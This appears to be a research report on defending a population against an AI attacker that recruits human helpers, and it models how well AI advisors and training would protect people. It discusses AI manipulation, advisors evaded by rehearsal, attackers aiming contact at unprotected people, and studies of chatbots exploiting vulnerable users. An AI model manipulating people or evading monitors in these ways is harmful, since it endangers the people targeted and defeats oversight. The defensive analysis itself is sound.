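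Another problem is that the experiments measure averages, while p concerns very unusual people. Suppose willingness to help follows a bell curve and only the most willing 1 in 10,000 would agree. If persuasion made everyone more willing by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by psychologists' standards, the number who agree would roughly double. Half a standard deviation would multiply it by more than six (own arithmetic). A modest average effect could therefore matter a great deal to an attacker who is looking for rare people. But it is not known whether willingness to do harm follows such a curve, or whether persuasion moves people at the extreme as far as it moves everyone else.

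### The case against powerful manipulation

Sceptics doubt that AI systems will persuade people to do much that they would not otherwise do, and older research on influence gives them some support. One well-known technique starts with a small request so that people will agree to a larger one. Its average effect across many studies is small, and in a good number of them it had no effect or backfired. Another technique starts with an outrageous request so that the real one seems modest. A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that this led more people to agree but had no statistically significant effect on whether they did what they had promised. This finding bears directly on p because an attacker needs people who carry out the task.

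Some sceptics also expect superhuman persuasion to arrive late. People have tried to influence each other and avoid being fooled for as long as they have lived in groups, so AI may have less room to surpass them at persuasion than at mathematics. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues weaken this argument for text conversations between strangers, where AI has already overtaken the experts they tested. The results don't show how AI would compare with a friend or with someone in the same room.

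The sceptical evidence is mostly about ordinary people and about changing the mind of a chosen person, so it is most convincing when the attacker needs someone in particular, such as the head of a company or one of a few hundred people with access. It is less relevant to an attacker that can try a million people and ignore all who refuse, because that attacker doesn't have to be good at changing minds if it can find people who are already willing or would do the job for money.

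Some findings in psychology also point the other way. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, about 65% of volunteers gave another person what they believed was the strongest available electric shock, because a scientist in the room told them to continue. The scientist had assured them that the shocks would do no lasting damage, so in that respect they resembled unwitting helpers. They also trusted the university they thought was responsible. An AI system that contacts strangers online lacks that trust unless it can use the name of an institution people trust.

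There is very little direct evidence from AI agents acting on their own. During the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. This is encouraging, but one refusal provides almost no information about p, because one in 20 maintainers would have refused even if 95% would have agreed.

### What state recruiters have found

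State intelligence services already approach strangers online and offer them money, which is the closest real case to the attacker in the worked example. Iran's campaign in Israel has the most detailed public record. Iranian agents send messages in bulk, mainly on Telegram, and begin by offering small paid jobs. Israel Hayom reports that on one day in December 2025, thousands of Israelis received the same text inviting them to cooperate with Iranian intelligence. Its article *Threatening messages from Iran sent to thousands of Israelis* (2026) describes another wave in May 2026.

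Counts of the people who ended up in court are reasonably good. The Jerusalem Post, citing the annual report of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, says that prosecutors indicted 25 people for spying for Iran in 2025 and that the agency thwarted 120 incidents. Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* gives a running total of 35 indictments with about 60 defendants. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives a similar number for the period since 2023, from a CNN investigation in May 2026. Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* cites police as saying that more than 60 "cases" have led to indictments, though "cases" probably means defendants.

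None of these sources says how many people Iran approached, and without that number p can't be calculated. We can only work out what p would be for different guesses. The table does this for the 60 people charged, and again on the assumption that there were five recruits for every one charged (own arithmetic; Israel has about 10 million people):

| People approached (assumed) | Agreement rate with 60 recruits | Agreement rate with 300 recruits |
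|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 33 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

The last row is a useful lower limit. If the charges are broadly correct, the 60 defendants would mean that at least 1 in 170,000 people took part, even if Iran had contacted everyone in Israel, including children. The true number of recruits is probably higher, because Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran* says investigators believe there are more suspects they have not caught.

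At the other end, JCFA, a research institute in Jerusalem, writes that even a 1% success rate from a thousand messages would be worthwhile for Iran. The 1% figure is an illustration and is probably too high for mass texts. If the December message had reached only 3,000 people and 1% had agreed, it would have produced 30 recruits, more than the number of people indicted in all of 2025 (own arithmetic).

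Most of these recruits did minor work, and far fewer seem to have been willing to commit violence. IBTimes UK describes a reservist whose Iranian handler asked him to kill his own commander for about $33,000. He is accused of filming military bases, but he did not kill the commander. Israel National News reports that another recruit, a student in contact with an Iranian handler, posed as an intelligence officer, and that he and his brother sold false information for about 100,000 shekels. The rate at which people would do serious harm could easily be a tenth of the rates in the table, or less.

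Money also affects whether people agree, and an AI system with funds could offer more of it. Mordechai Maman, a 72-year-old accused of discussing plans to kill Israel's prime minister, received 5,000 euros for attending meetings, according to the Washington Institute. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) quotes him telling interrogators that he did not know what he would have done for a million dollars.

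The Iranian figures can overstate or understate how many people would agree. The agents look for people who are short of money, so a random sample would probably be less willing. On the other hand, most recruits knew they were dealing with an enemy state during a war and could go to prison for up to 15 years. An attacker posing as an ordinary client would put off fewer people. An AI system could also hold a long conversation with everyone who receives its first message, whereas human handlers have to choose whom to pursue.

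Russian services have recruited saboteurs in Europe in a similar way. In one case, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group used Telegram to recruit a young man who arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse in March 2024. As in Israel, such cases become known through arrests, so researchers can learn something about the people who agreed but not how many ignored the offer.

### A range for the agreement rate

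For people who know they are helping with serious harm, a reasonable guess for p is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. For small paid jobs on behalf of someone the helper knows to be hostile, the Iranian cases suggest between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. For harmless-looking work from an apparently normal employer, 1 in 100 or more seems plausible. These ranges are judgements based on thin evidence, and a determined attacker with money and good pitches could exceed them. The worked example's 1 in 10,000 is in the middle range, so it is too high for an openly murderous plan and much too low for one in which every task can be disguised.

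The low end makes a real difference. With p at 1 in a million, an attacker that approaches a million people can expect a single helper, and it has an 8% chance of finding three even if nobody has any protection. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 99.7%. The next table shows the coverage needed to hold the attacker's chance of success to 5%, for plans that need different numbers of helpers (own arithmetic, with a million people approached and perfect protection):

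| Agreement rate | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 94.9% | 18% | none needed | none needed |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 91.8% | 46% | none needed |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 99.92% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9995% | 99.992% | 99.95% | 99.2% |

The dispute over k, the number of helpers a plan needs, matters as much as the dispute over persuasion. At an agreement rate of 1 in 10,000, a plan that needs 100 people fails 95% of the time once 16% of the population has perfect protection. If AI systems took over most of the work and brought k down to three, a 95% failure rate would require perfect protection for 99.2% of the population. For a plan that needs only one person, the required coverage is about 95% or higher at every agreement rate in the table.

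## How well advisors and training protect a person

Most of the coverage figures so far assume perfect protection, with an efficacy E of 1. No trial has found anything close to that. In the two trials that counted people's decisions, advisors that gave live warnings cut the share of people who made a manipulated choice by a quarter to a half. Training people in advance has usually had a smaller effect.

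### Advisors that warn during a conversation

The warden experiment measures E most directly. Wachowiak and colleagues asked 120 volunteers to make four decisions each: which of two candidates to hire, how much of a computer to open to a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The volunteers discussed each decision with an AI. In two of the four conversations, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some volunteers had a warden throughout, and the rest never had one.

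The overall fall from 65.4% to 30.4% is an average, and the warden's effect varied considerably between decisions. The warden cut the manipulator's success by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for computer access and 38 for the board pitch. For hiring the cut was only 19 points, which could have been chance. Without a warden, the manipulator succeeded about as often in hiring as in the other decisions, so E was roughly 0.3 for hiring and 0.7 for investing (own arithmetic). One possible reason is that a user can check a warning about a fund against the fund's odds and fees, whereas assessing a warning about unfairness to a job candidate depends on judgement.

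Even the average is uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size, each group made about 120 manipulated decisions, which gives a 95% interval for E of about 0.37 to 0.66 (own arithmetic, treating the decisions as independent). The volunteers were also young, just under 30 on average, and had signed up online for paid studies.

Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the volunteers with language models, which let them run more than 16,000 conversations across 14 kinds of decision. In one set of these simulations, the manipulator was always the strongest model in its family and the target the weakest, while the strength of the warden varied (efficacy is own arithmetic):

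| Warden | Manipulator's success | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | |
| As weak as the target | 13.5% | 0.61 |
| In between | 12.8% | 0.63 |
| As strong as the manipulator | 10.8% | 0.69 |

A weak warden did nearly as well as a strong one, which is encouraging because an attacker may have a better model than the one that runs on people's phones. But the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human volunteers did, and Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the simulations for comparing wardens, not for estimating how people would behave. The manipulator's success was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed warning with no explanation.

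Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, found a smaller effect. Their advisor was a cartoon dog beside the chat window, which barked when a separate language model classed a message as manipulative. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them at ten points, for instance by flattering them or by praising the worse of two hotels. There were 30 people in each of five groups (efficacy is own arithmetic):

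| Protection | Share of steered decisions that went the chatbot's way | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | |
| Briefing on five tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 0.16 |
| The same briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 0.17 |
| Live warning that the user can dismiss | 53.7% | 0.25 |
| Live warning that the user must answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.12 |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no protection. With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the other three designs may also help. The researchers had predicted that making people write a reply would work best, but it had the smallest measured effect of the four.

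As in the warden experiment, protection seems to have worked best where people could check the facts. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss. We calculate from these figures an efficacy of about 0.74 for this one choice.

Participants rarely noticed the manipulation. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Those who got the dismissable warning followed the chatbot less, but they flagged about as few manipulative messages as the unprotected group and reported no more manipulation afterwards. Awareness is therefore a poor proxy for E, and a protected person may turn down an attacker without realizing there is anything to report.

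### A change in belief is not an action

The largest of the three advisor trials, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in belief rather than decisions. In it, 488 people asked an AI for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money, while the AI secretly pushed a harmful view. After the AI's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a label on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could click for an explanation. Everyone rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People with the labels moved 3.3 points towards the AI's view, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them.

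DISARM comes closer to showing what perfect detection could achieve than what an advisor can do now, so its result should not be read as an efficacy of 0.78. The labels came from the manipulating AI's own plan, which a real advisor could not see. When Smith and colleagues tried a separate model that had only the text of the conversation, its labels hardly agreed with those of human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. An advisor may not need to name the right tactic to be useful, though, since the warden also had only the conversation to go on and still helped.

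The other problem is that E is based on how many people act, while Smith and colleagues asked participants whether they planned to follow the AI's advice. The labels reduced these plans by about half a standard deviation and ratings of the AI's ethics and good intentions by more than 0.8 standard deviations. People can therefore distrust an AI that an advisor warns them about and still plan to follow some of its advice, and many plans are never carried out.

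The same change in belief can also give very different efficacies. Suppose that beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, close to what Smith and colleagues measured before the conversations, and that people act once their belief passes some level. If half of them would have acted anyway, a shift of 15.3 points raises the share who act to 78% and a shift of 3.3 points raises it to 57%, so E is about 0.27. If only 1 in 10,000 would have acted anyway, the same shifts raise the share to about 16 and 2 in 10,000, so E is about 0.88 (own arithmetic). The second case looks more like recruitment, but like the earlier bell-curve estimate, it assumes that the beliefs of people at the extreme shift as far as everyone else's.

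### Training people in advance

Training could protect people in conversations that no advisor sees, and it costs much less than an advisor. One form of training, *psychological inoculation* or prebunking, is named after vaccination. It warns people that someone may try to manipulate them and shows them a weakened example, so that they recognize the technique later.

The best-known large test is by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five videos, each about a minute and a half long, on techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. In six randomized studies, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then judged invented social media posts. In the first five studies, which tested one video each, the videos improved people's ability to recognize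 a technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had a smaller effect on what people were willing to share, 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, and for two of the five videos this effect was not statistically significant.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them. Within a day, YouTube showed some of the viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. They did slightly better than similar users who had not seen a video. If about half of people answer such a question correctly, the difference is about 4 or 5 percentage points (own arithmetic), just under the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The videos reached almost as many people as the worked example contains, so reaching them was evidently not the hard part. The field study measured only whether people could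 name a technique when asked, because YouTube does not release data on what its users do.

Outside a test, people aren't told to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed more than 3,800 people either the emotional language video or a control video while they scrolled through a simulated feed. The inoculation video made no reliable difference to sharing when the feed contained real tweets, or when it contained invented posts that used several techniques. It reduced sharing, by 0.16 standard deviations, only when every post in the feed was invented and used the technique covered in the video. A recruiter's message would arrive among ordinary messages, so the first two results seem a better guide to how well the video would protect someone from it.

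Reviews that pool many experiments find more benefit from inoculation, though mostly on tests of judgement. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 people. Inoculation improved their ability to tell true from false information by a fifth of a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to share false information. A newer meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2026) examined whether inoculation simply makes people doubt everything. It covered 33 experiments with 37,075 people and, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found better discernment without general distrust.

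Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to improve what the training teaches. They identified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a briefing on which strategies are common and which tend to occur together. They added a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. In their experiment with 749 Americans, the briefing did not change belief in true claims. It widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but this was not statistically significant. For claims on unfamiliar topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points, which was statistically significant.

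The same briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points for a language model simulating survey respondents. This suggests that a manual of manipulation techniques may help an advisor more than it helps the advisor's user. Without the reminder, one of the two models that Guo and colleagues tested became more suspicious of true claims but not of false ones. An advisor that did the same would mostly produce false alarms.

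Phishing tests resemble recruitment more closely, because they record what people do when a message reaches them at work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who fell for an email immediately saw training material, except those in a control group. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. That is an efficacy of 0.17 if one untrained employee in ten fails a typical test, and 0.09 if one in five does (own arithmetic). Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

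The choice of email made far more difference than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy. An attacker can therefore raise its success rate by switching to a better pitch much more than such training lowers it. *Phishing in Organizations* reports a 15-month company experiment in which training employees after a failed test made them more likely to fall for later emails.

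### Repeated approaches

An attacker whose first attempt fails can come back under another name. This helps more against a protection that only lowers each person's chance of agreeing, which epidemiologists call *leaky*, than against one that makes some people immune and does nothing for the rest, which they call *all-or-nothing*. Let q be the chance that an unprotected person agrees on a single try, and suppose that the attacker makes m independent tries. The chance that a protected person agrees at least once is then

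- 1 − (1 − q(1 − E))^m if the protection is leaky
- (1 − E) × (1 − (1 − q)^m) if it is all-or-nothing

Leaky protection has to hold on all m tries, whereas all-or-nothing protection leaves only a share 1 − E of people who can ever agree. The table applies both formulas to the warden results, where q is 65.4% and E is 0.535 (own arithmetic):

| Tries | No protection | Leaky | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
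| 1 | 65% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 88% | 52% | 41% |
| 3 | 96% | 66% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 84% | 46% |
| 10 | ~100% | 97% | 46% |

If a warden's protection is leaky, three tries against a protected person succeed about as often as one try against an unprotected person, and after ten tries the warden makes almost no difference. If the protection is all-or-nothing, more than half of the warden's users stay safe however many times the attacker tries.

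The contrast is less obvious when agreement is as rare as in the worked example. If every person has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of agreeing to each approach, 20 rounds produce about 20 times as many helpers under either kind of protection, and E stays almost the same. But it is more likely that most people would never agree and a few would be quite willing.

If 200 people in the million each have a 50% chance of agreeing on any one try, and nobody else would ever agree, the attacker can still expect 100 helpers from one round with no protection. If everyone has an advisor with an efficacy of 0.99, the attacker can expect one helper after one round and has an 8% chance of finding the three it needs, whether the protection is leaky or all-or-nothing. After 20 rounds with leaky protection, about 19 of the 200 will have agreed, and the attacker is almost certain to succeed. All-or-nothing protection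 leaves only about two of the 200 without immunity, so the attacker's chance can never rise above about 32% (own arithmetic). A trial with one attempt per person could therefore be badly misleading about an attacker who keeps trying.

Real attempts are not independent. Someone who has already refused is probably harder to persuade than average, and a warning may make them more careful the next time. But the attacker also learns which arguments failed. In the UC San Diego Health trial, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one phishing link by the end, although most individual emails fooled only a small minority.

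Researchers would have to attack the same protected people many times to find out which kind of protection an advisor gives. The warden trial had only two manipulated decisions per person. Its results suggest the protection is somewhat leaky, because the warden helped much more with some decisions than with others, and an attacker could keep changing the pitch until it found one that worked. A firm rule may be closer to all-or-nothing. A person who never does paid tasks for strangers met online is safe from every version of that offer as long as they keep the rule.

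### Fading effects, ignored warnings and false alarms

Most trials measure protection immediately after training, as did 35 of the 42 studies in the review by Lu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues did not test how long their briefing's effect lasted. As an illustration, if a yearly course started with an efficacy of 0.2 and lost half of its effect every month, its average efficacy over the year would be about 0.02 (own arithmetic). A single result from the day of the training therefore cannot represent how well protected a population is months later.

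An advisor has an advantage here because it is present in every conversation and the user doesn't have to remember anything. But people get used to warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that computer users pay less attention to a security warning each time they see it, although changing its appearance slows the decline. Users also disregard warnings more often when the warnings interrupt a task. The three advisor trials each tested people over a few conversations at most, so they can't show how many users would still read the warnings after a month.

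Ignored warnings seem to be the main limit on the AI Watchdog design. If a protection works only when the advisor detects the manipulation and the user heeds the warning, E is roughly the share detected multiplied by the share heeded. The classifier caught about 87% of the scripted manipulations in the group with dismissable warnings, so an efficacy of 0.25 implies that a warning changed the outcome only about 29% of the time. Perfect detection would have raised E only to about 0.29 (own arithmetic). Reaching an efficacy of 0.97, the minimum for break-even coverage in the worked example, would require both shares to be at least 0.97.

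A more sensitive advisor raises more false alarms. For each person in the same group, the classifier raised about four alerts on the 18 messages that the researchers had scripted as harmless. In the warden experiment, users with a warden followed honest advice 8.6 percentage points less often. Some of that drop did real harm, because in the hiring decision the warden too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of it was fairly harmless, as when people declined to share a whole folder and offered the coding assistant the one file it needed.

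The balance between real and false alarms would be much worse in everyday life, because hardly any conversations are recruitment attempts. If someone has 1,000 conversations a year, one of them with a recruiter, an advisor that catches 90% of recruiters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would raise about 50 false alarms a year and at most one real one (own arithmetic). A sensible person might well switch it off. Others may never use it because it has to read everything they write. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

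Every user who gives up on an advisor reduces coverage. If everyone started with a perfect advisor and one person in ten gave up on it, coverage would fall to 90%, a level at which the attacker in the worked example almost always succeeds. An advisor that warned users only about requests for money, access or secrecy would annoy them less, and might protect more of them even if it missed some attacks. Nobody has yet run the months-long trial that could settle this.

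### The efficacy these trials support

The evidence supports an E of about 0.25 to 0.55 for a live advisor against a single attempt. A reasonable range for training in advance is zero to 0.2. Even if everyone in the worked example had a live advisor with an E in the first range, the attacker could expect at least 45 helpers (own arithmetic), so protection this weak is mainly useful in a small group of people with special access.

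Even these figures may not apply to recruitment, because the trials only tested whether people chose certain hotels and funds, shared posts or clicked on links. In the two trials that measured decisions with an advisor, unprotected participants made the choice the manipulator wanted in about two thirds or more of their decisions, whereas a recruiter is looking for the few people who would help. Efficacy could be lower among those people, because someone who wants the money or shares the attacker's aims is unlikely to heed a warning. It could also be higher, because someone who would unknowingly help with a crime may stop once an advisor explains the task's purpose.

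The trials also did not test manipulating AIs trained to get past a warden or a watchdog. The ones they used worked from scripts or general instructions. An attacker with its own copy of the advisor could rehearse thousands of conversations and keep only the approaches that raise no warning. Weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones against manipulators without such practice, but this may not hold against an attacker that has rehearsed.

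## Uneven coverage and protections that fail together

The calculations for partial coverage assume that people with advisors are as willing to help an attacker as anyone else. They also assume that the attacker can't tell who has an advisor, and that advisors make mistakes independently of one another. If any of these assumptions is false, average coverage can be a poor guide to the attacker's chances.

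### When the most willing people have the least protection

Suppose a tenth of the population is ten times as likely to agree as everyone else. Half of this group has a perfect advisor, compared with 95% of the rest, so average coverage is 90.5%. For the overall agreement rate to stay at 1 in 10,000, the willing group has to agree at a rate of 1 in 1,900 and everyone else at 1 in 19,000. With no protection, the 100,000 people in the willing group would supply about 53 of the attacker's 100 expected helpers, and the other 900,000 would supply about 47. With the advisors in place:

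- half of the 53 are unprotected, which leaves about 26 helpers
- 5% of the 47 are unprotected, which leaves about 2

The attacker can therefore expect about 29 helpers, compared with 9.5 if coverage were even. A plan that needs three helpers will almost certainly succeed in both cases, but a plan that needs ten has a 48% chance of success with even coverage and is nearly certain to succeed with uneven coverage (own arithmetic).

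The number of helpers depends on average coverage weighted by how likely each person is to agree. In this example, that weighted average is only 71%. The gap between weighted and unweighted coverage also matters for small plans when coverage is very high. In the earlier case, an uncovered 1% who were unusually willing raised the attacker's chance from 8% to 88%.

Uneven coverage can also favour the defenders. If they knew who was most at risk, they could do far more with each advisor by protecting those people first. In the first example, giving advisors to the 50,000 unprotected people in the willing group would cut the expected number of helpers from 29 to about 2. Giving them to the 45,000 unprotected people in the rest of the population would cut it only to 26 (own arithmetic).

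Identifying those people is difficult. The closest evidence concerns fraud, mostly among older adults. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* found that susceptibility was higher among participants who were older or had fewer years of education, although the link with education was no longer significant once the analysis included cognitive ability. Black participants were less susceptible than white participants, a difference equivalent to being 16 years younger. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, note that researchers disagree on whether older people are defrauded more often.

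Personality may be more informative than demographics. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 people in Ontario aged 60 to 90. Fraud victims did not differ demographically from the others, but they reported lower cognitive ability and scored lower on conscientiousness and the trait honesty-humility. People low in honesty-humility tend to be more tempted by easy gains, so this trait seems relevant to recruitment. But a fraud victim loses money, while a helper may expect to make some, so victims and helpers may be quite different people.

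Personal AI advisors are too new for us to know much about who would use them, but vaccination is a rough parallel. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles* (Munday, Atkins and colleagues, 2024) reports that unvaccinated people in the Netherlands, as in other rich countries, are more likely to have low incomes or to be migrants. People on low incomes might be less likely to have an advisor if advisors cost money, and they might also be more likely to accept paid work from a stranger. People can also switch an advisor off, and those who want to take a dubious offer have the most reason to.

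### An attacker that looks for the unprotected

With random contact, a fraction c of the attacker's approaches reach people who have an advisor. An attacker that could tell who has no advisor would waste none of them. The table compares the two for an attacker that can approach a million people in a population of 100 million (own arithmetic, with perfect protection, p = 1 in 10,000 and k = 3):

| Coverage | Unprotected people | Expected helpers, random contact | Success | Expected helpers, aimed contact | Success |
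|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000,000 | 100 | ~100% | 100 | ~100% |
| 90% | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.7% | 100 | ~100% |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 8% | 100 | ~100% |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 10 | 99.7% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 0.01 | ~0% | 1 | 8% |

If the attacker aims its contact at unprotected people, the first 99% of coverage does not change the number of helpers it gets, because at least a million unprotected people remain to approach. Above 99%, it gets as many helpers as an attacker that could approach all 100 million people.

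Higher coverage does make unprotected people harder to find. Let s be the effort of checking whether someone has an advisor, as a fraction of the effort of approaching them. At coverage c, the attacker has to check 1/(1 − c) people on average to find one who is unprotected, so finding and approaching that person takes as much effort as 1 + s/(1 − c) approaches. Contacting people at random takes 1/(1 − c) approaches. If checking takes a hundredth of the effort of approaching, reaching one unprotected person at 99% coverage takes the effort of 2 approaches with checking and 100 without. Finding three helpers then takes as much effort as 60,000 approaches instead of 3 million (own arithmetic). If checking takes as much effort as approaching, the attacker gains nothing by checking first.

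Designers of advisors can therefore help by making it hard for outsiders to tell who has one. Contact would still not be fully random, because an attacker could use other characteristics to guess whom to approach. In the example with the willing tenth, an attacker that approached only that group would find 26 of the 29 helpers with a tenth as many approaches.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to single out susceptible people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of a therapy chatbot's users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Telling users apart was easier than it would be with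 real strangers, because the researchers had included hints in each user's background about how gullible or independent they were. Even so, a test that samples ordinary users could easily miss this behaviour.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models a hidden goal in conversations with simulated customers, such as promoting a voucher over a larger refund. Fourteen pushed the goal, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never did. Twelve used a customer's distress or money troubles to push it. In the nine open-source models, this kind of pressure was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was no problem. The models put less pressure on customers who said they knew little about the subject than on those who claimed to know a lot, so they didn't exploit every apparent weakness.

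### Measles where nearly everyone is vaccinated

Measles shows how much can depend on where the unprotected people are. For nearly 30 years, more than 98% of children in the Netherlands have had a first dose of measles vaccine by age two, above the 95% that countries usually aim for. Yet an outbreak in 2013 and 2014 infected about 30,000 people. Many of the unvaccinated children belong to Orthodox Protestant families, who tend to send their children to the same schools.

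Munday and colleagues built a model of the outbreak from government records covering more than 99% of Dutch schoolchildren. They linked two schools whenever children from the same household attended both, and gave each school its own estimated vaccination rate. They then ran 1,000 simulated outbreaks from the two schools where the real one probably began. They also tried two variations, each of which removed part of the pattern:

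| Model | Average number of infections |
|---|---|
| Vaccination rates by school, schools linked by siblings | 24,310 |
| Vaccination rates by postcode, schools linked by siblings | 624 |
| Vaccination rates by school, schools linked by distance | 2,708 |

Spreading the unvaccinated children across schools according to where they lived made the average outbreak 39 times smaller (own arithmetic). The full model was also much better at predicting which areas would have cases, even though it left out all infections outside schools and homes.

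Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, account for clustering in the herd immunity threshold by multiplying R by a factor φ. This factor measures how much more likely an unvaccinated person's contacts are to be unvaccinated than the average person is. With a perfect vaccine and vaccination coverage c, R = R0(1 − c)φ, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(R0φ). For an R0 of 15, strong clustering gives a φ of about 1.7 and raises the threshold from 93% to 96%. In their simulations at 95% coverage, the chance that one case started an outbreak was 23% with strong clustering and zero without it.

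Clusters matter for measles because unvaccinated children infect each other. An AI system that contacts everyone directly would, on average, recruit the same number of helpers from 50,000 equally willing people without advisors whether those people lived in one town or across the country. Clustering helps this attacker only by making unprotected people easier to find, though it would matter more if recruits brought in people they knew.

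Clustering and aimed contact also affect coverage targets differently. Clustering raises the measles threshold by a few percentage points, and health officials can respond by vaccinating more children in the affected schools. In the aimed-contact example, break-even coverage rises from 97% to 99.97%, so the share of people who can be left uncovered falls from 3% to 0.03% (own arithmetic).

### When every advisor misses the same thing

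Millions of people might use advisors built on the same language model, and a manipulation tactic that gets past one advisor would probably get past the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes widespread reliance on a few models as creating single points of failure, where one fault can affect many applications at once.

Let f be the chance that the attacker has a method that defeats every advisor. If it does, the attacker's chance of success is the same as at zero coverage. If it doesn't, the chance depends on actual coverage in the usual way, so

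total risk = f × (risk at zero coverage) + (1 − f) × (risk at actual coverage)

The table applies this to the worked example with f = 5% (own arithmetic, with advisors that are perfect unless the shared flaw exists):

| Coverage | Success with no shared flaw | Success with f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 97% | 58% | 60% |
| 99% | 8% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% |

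The attacker's chance of success can't fall below about 5%, no matter how many people have advisors. This minimum is lower if the attacker might have failed anyway. For example, with an agreement rate of 1 in a million, the attacker has only an 8% chance at zero coverage, so the minimum is 0.4%.

Nobody knows what f is for personal advisors, and it would probably depend on how hard attackers look for a flaw. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest one way advisors could come to share a flaw. They trained detectors to recognize when an assistant was exploiting a customer's vulnerability, and the best were right 79% of the time. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training examples. Advisors from different companies could share this weakness if they learned from similar examples.

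### Whether different advisors would help

One response is to give people different advisors. In *Mosaic vaccination* (2021), McLeod, Wahl and Mideo studied a similar idea for viruses that evolve to escape immunity. They modelled a population in which people receive different vaccines against the same disease, and found that this often led to fewer infections than giving everyone the same one. They describe variety as a hedge against the worst case that may also mean missing the best case.

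The hedge can backfire when the attacker needs only a few helpers. Suppose everyone has an advisor, the population is divided equally among several makes, and each make independently has a 5% chance of failing completely. The table shows the attacker's chance of success in the worked example and for a plan that needs 80 helpers (own arithmetic):

| Number of makes | Success if k = 3 | Success if k = 80 |
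|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 40% | ~0% |
| 100 | 77% | ~0% |

With ten makes, the failure of any one exposes 100,000 people, ten of whom can be expected to help the attacker. That is more than enough for a plan that needs three helpers, and the attacker now has ten chances to find a flaw. A plan that needs 80 helpers fails unless most of the makes fail together. Variety across the population therefore protects against large plans but makes small ones more likely to succeed.

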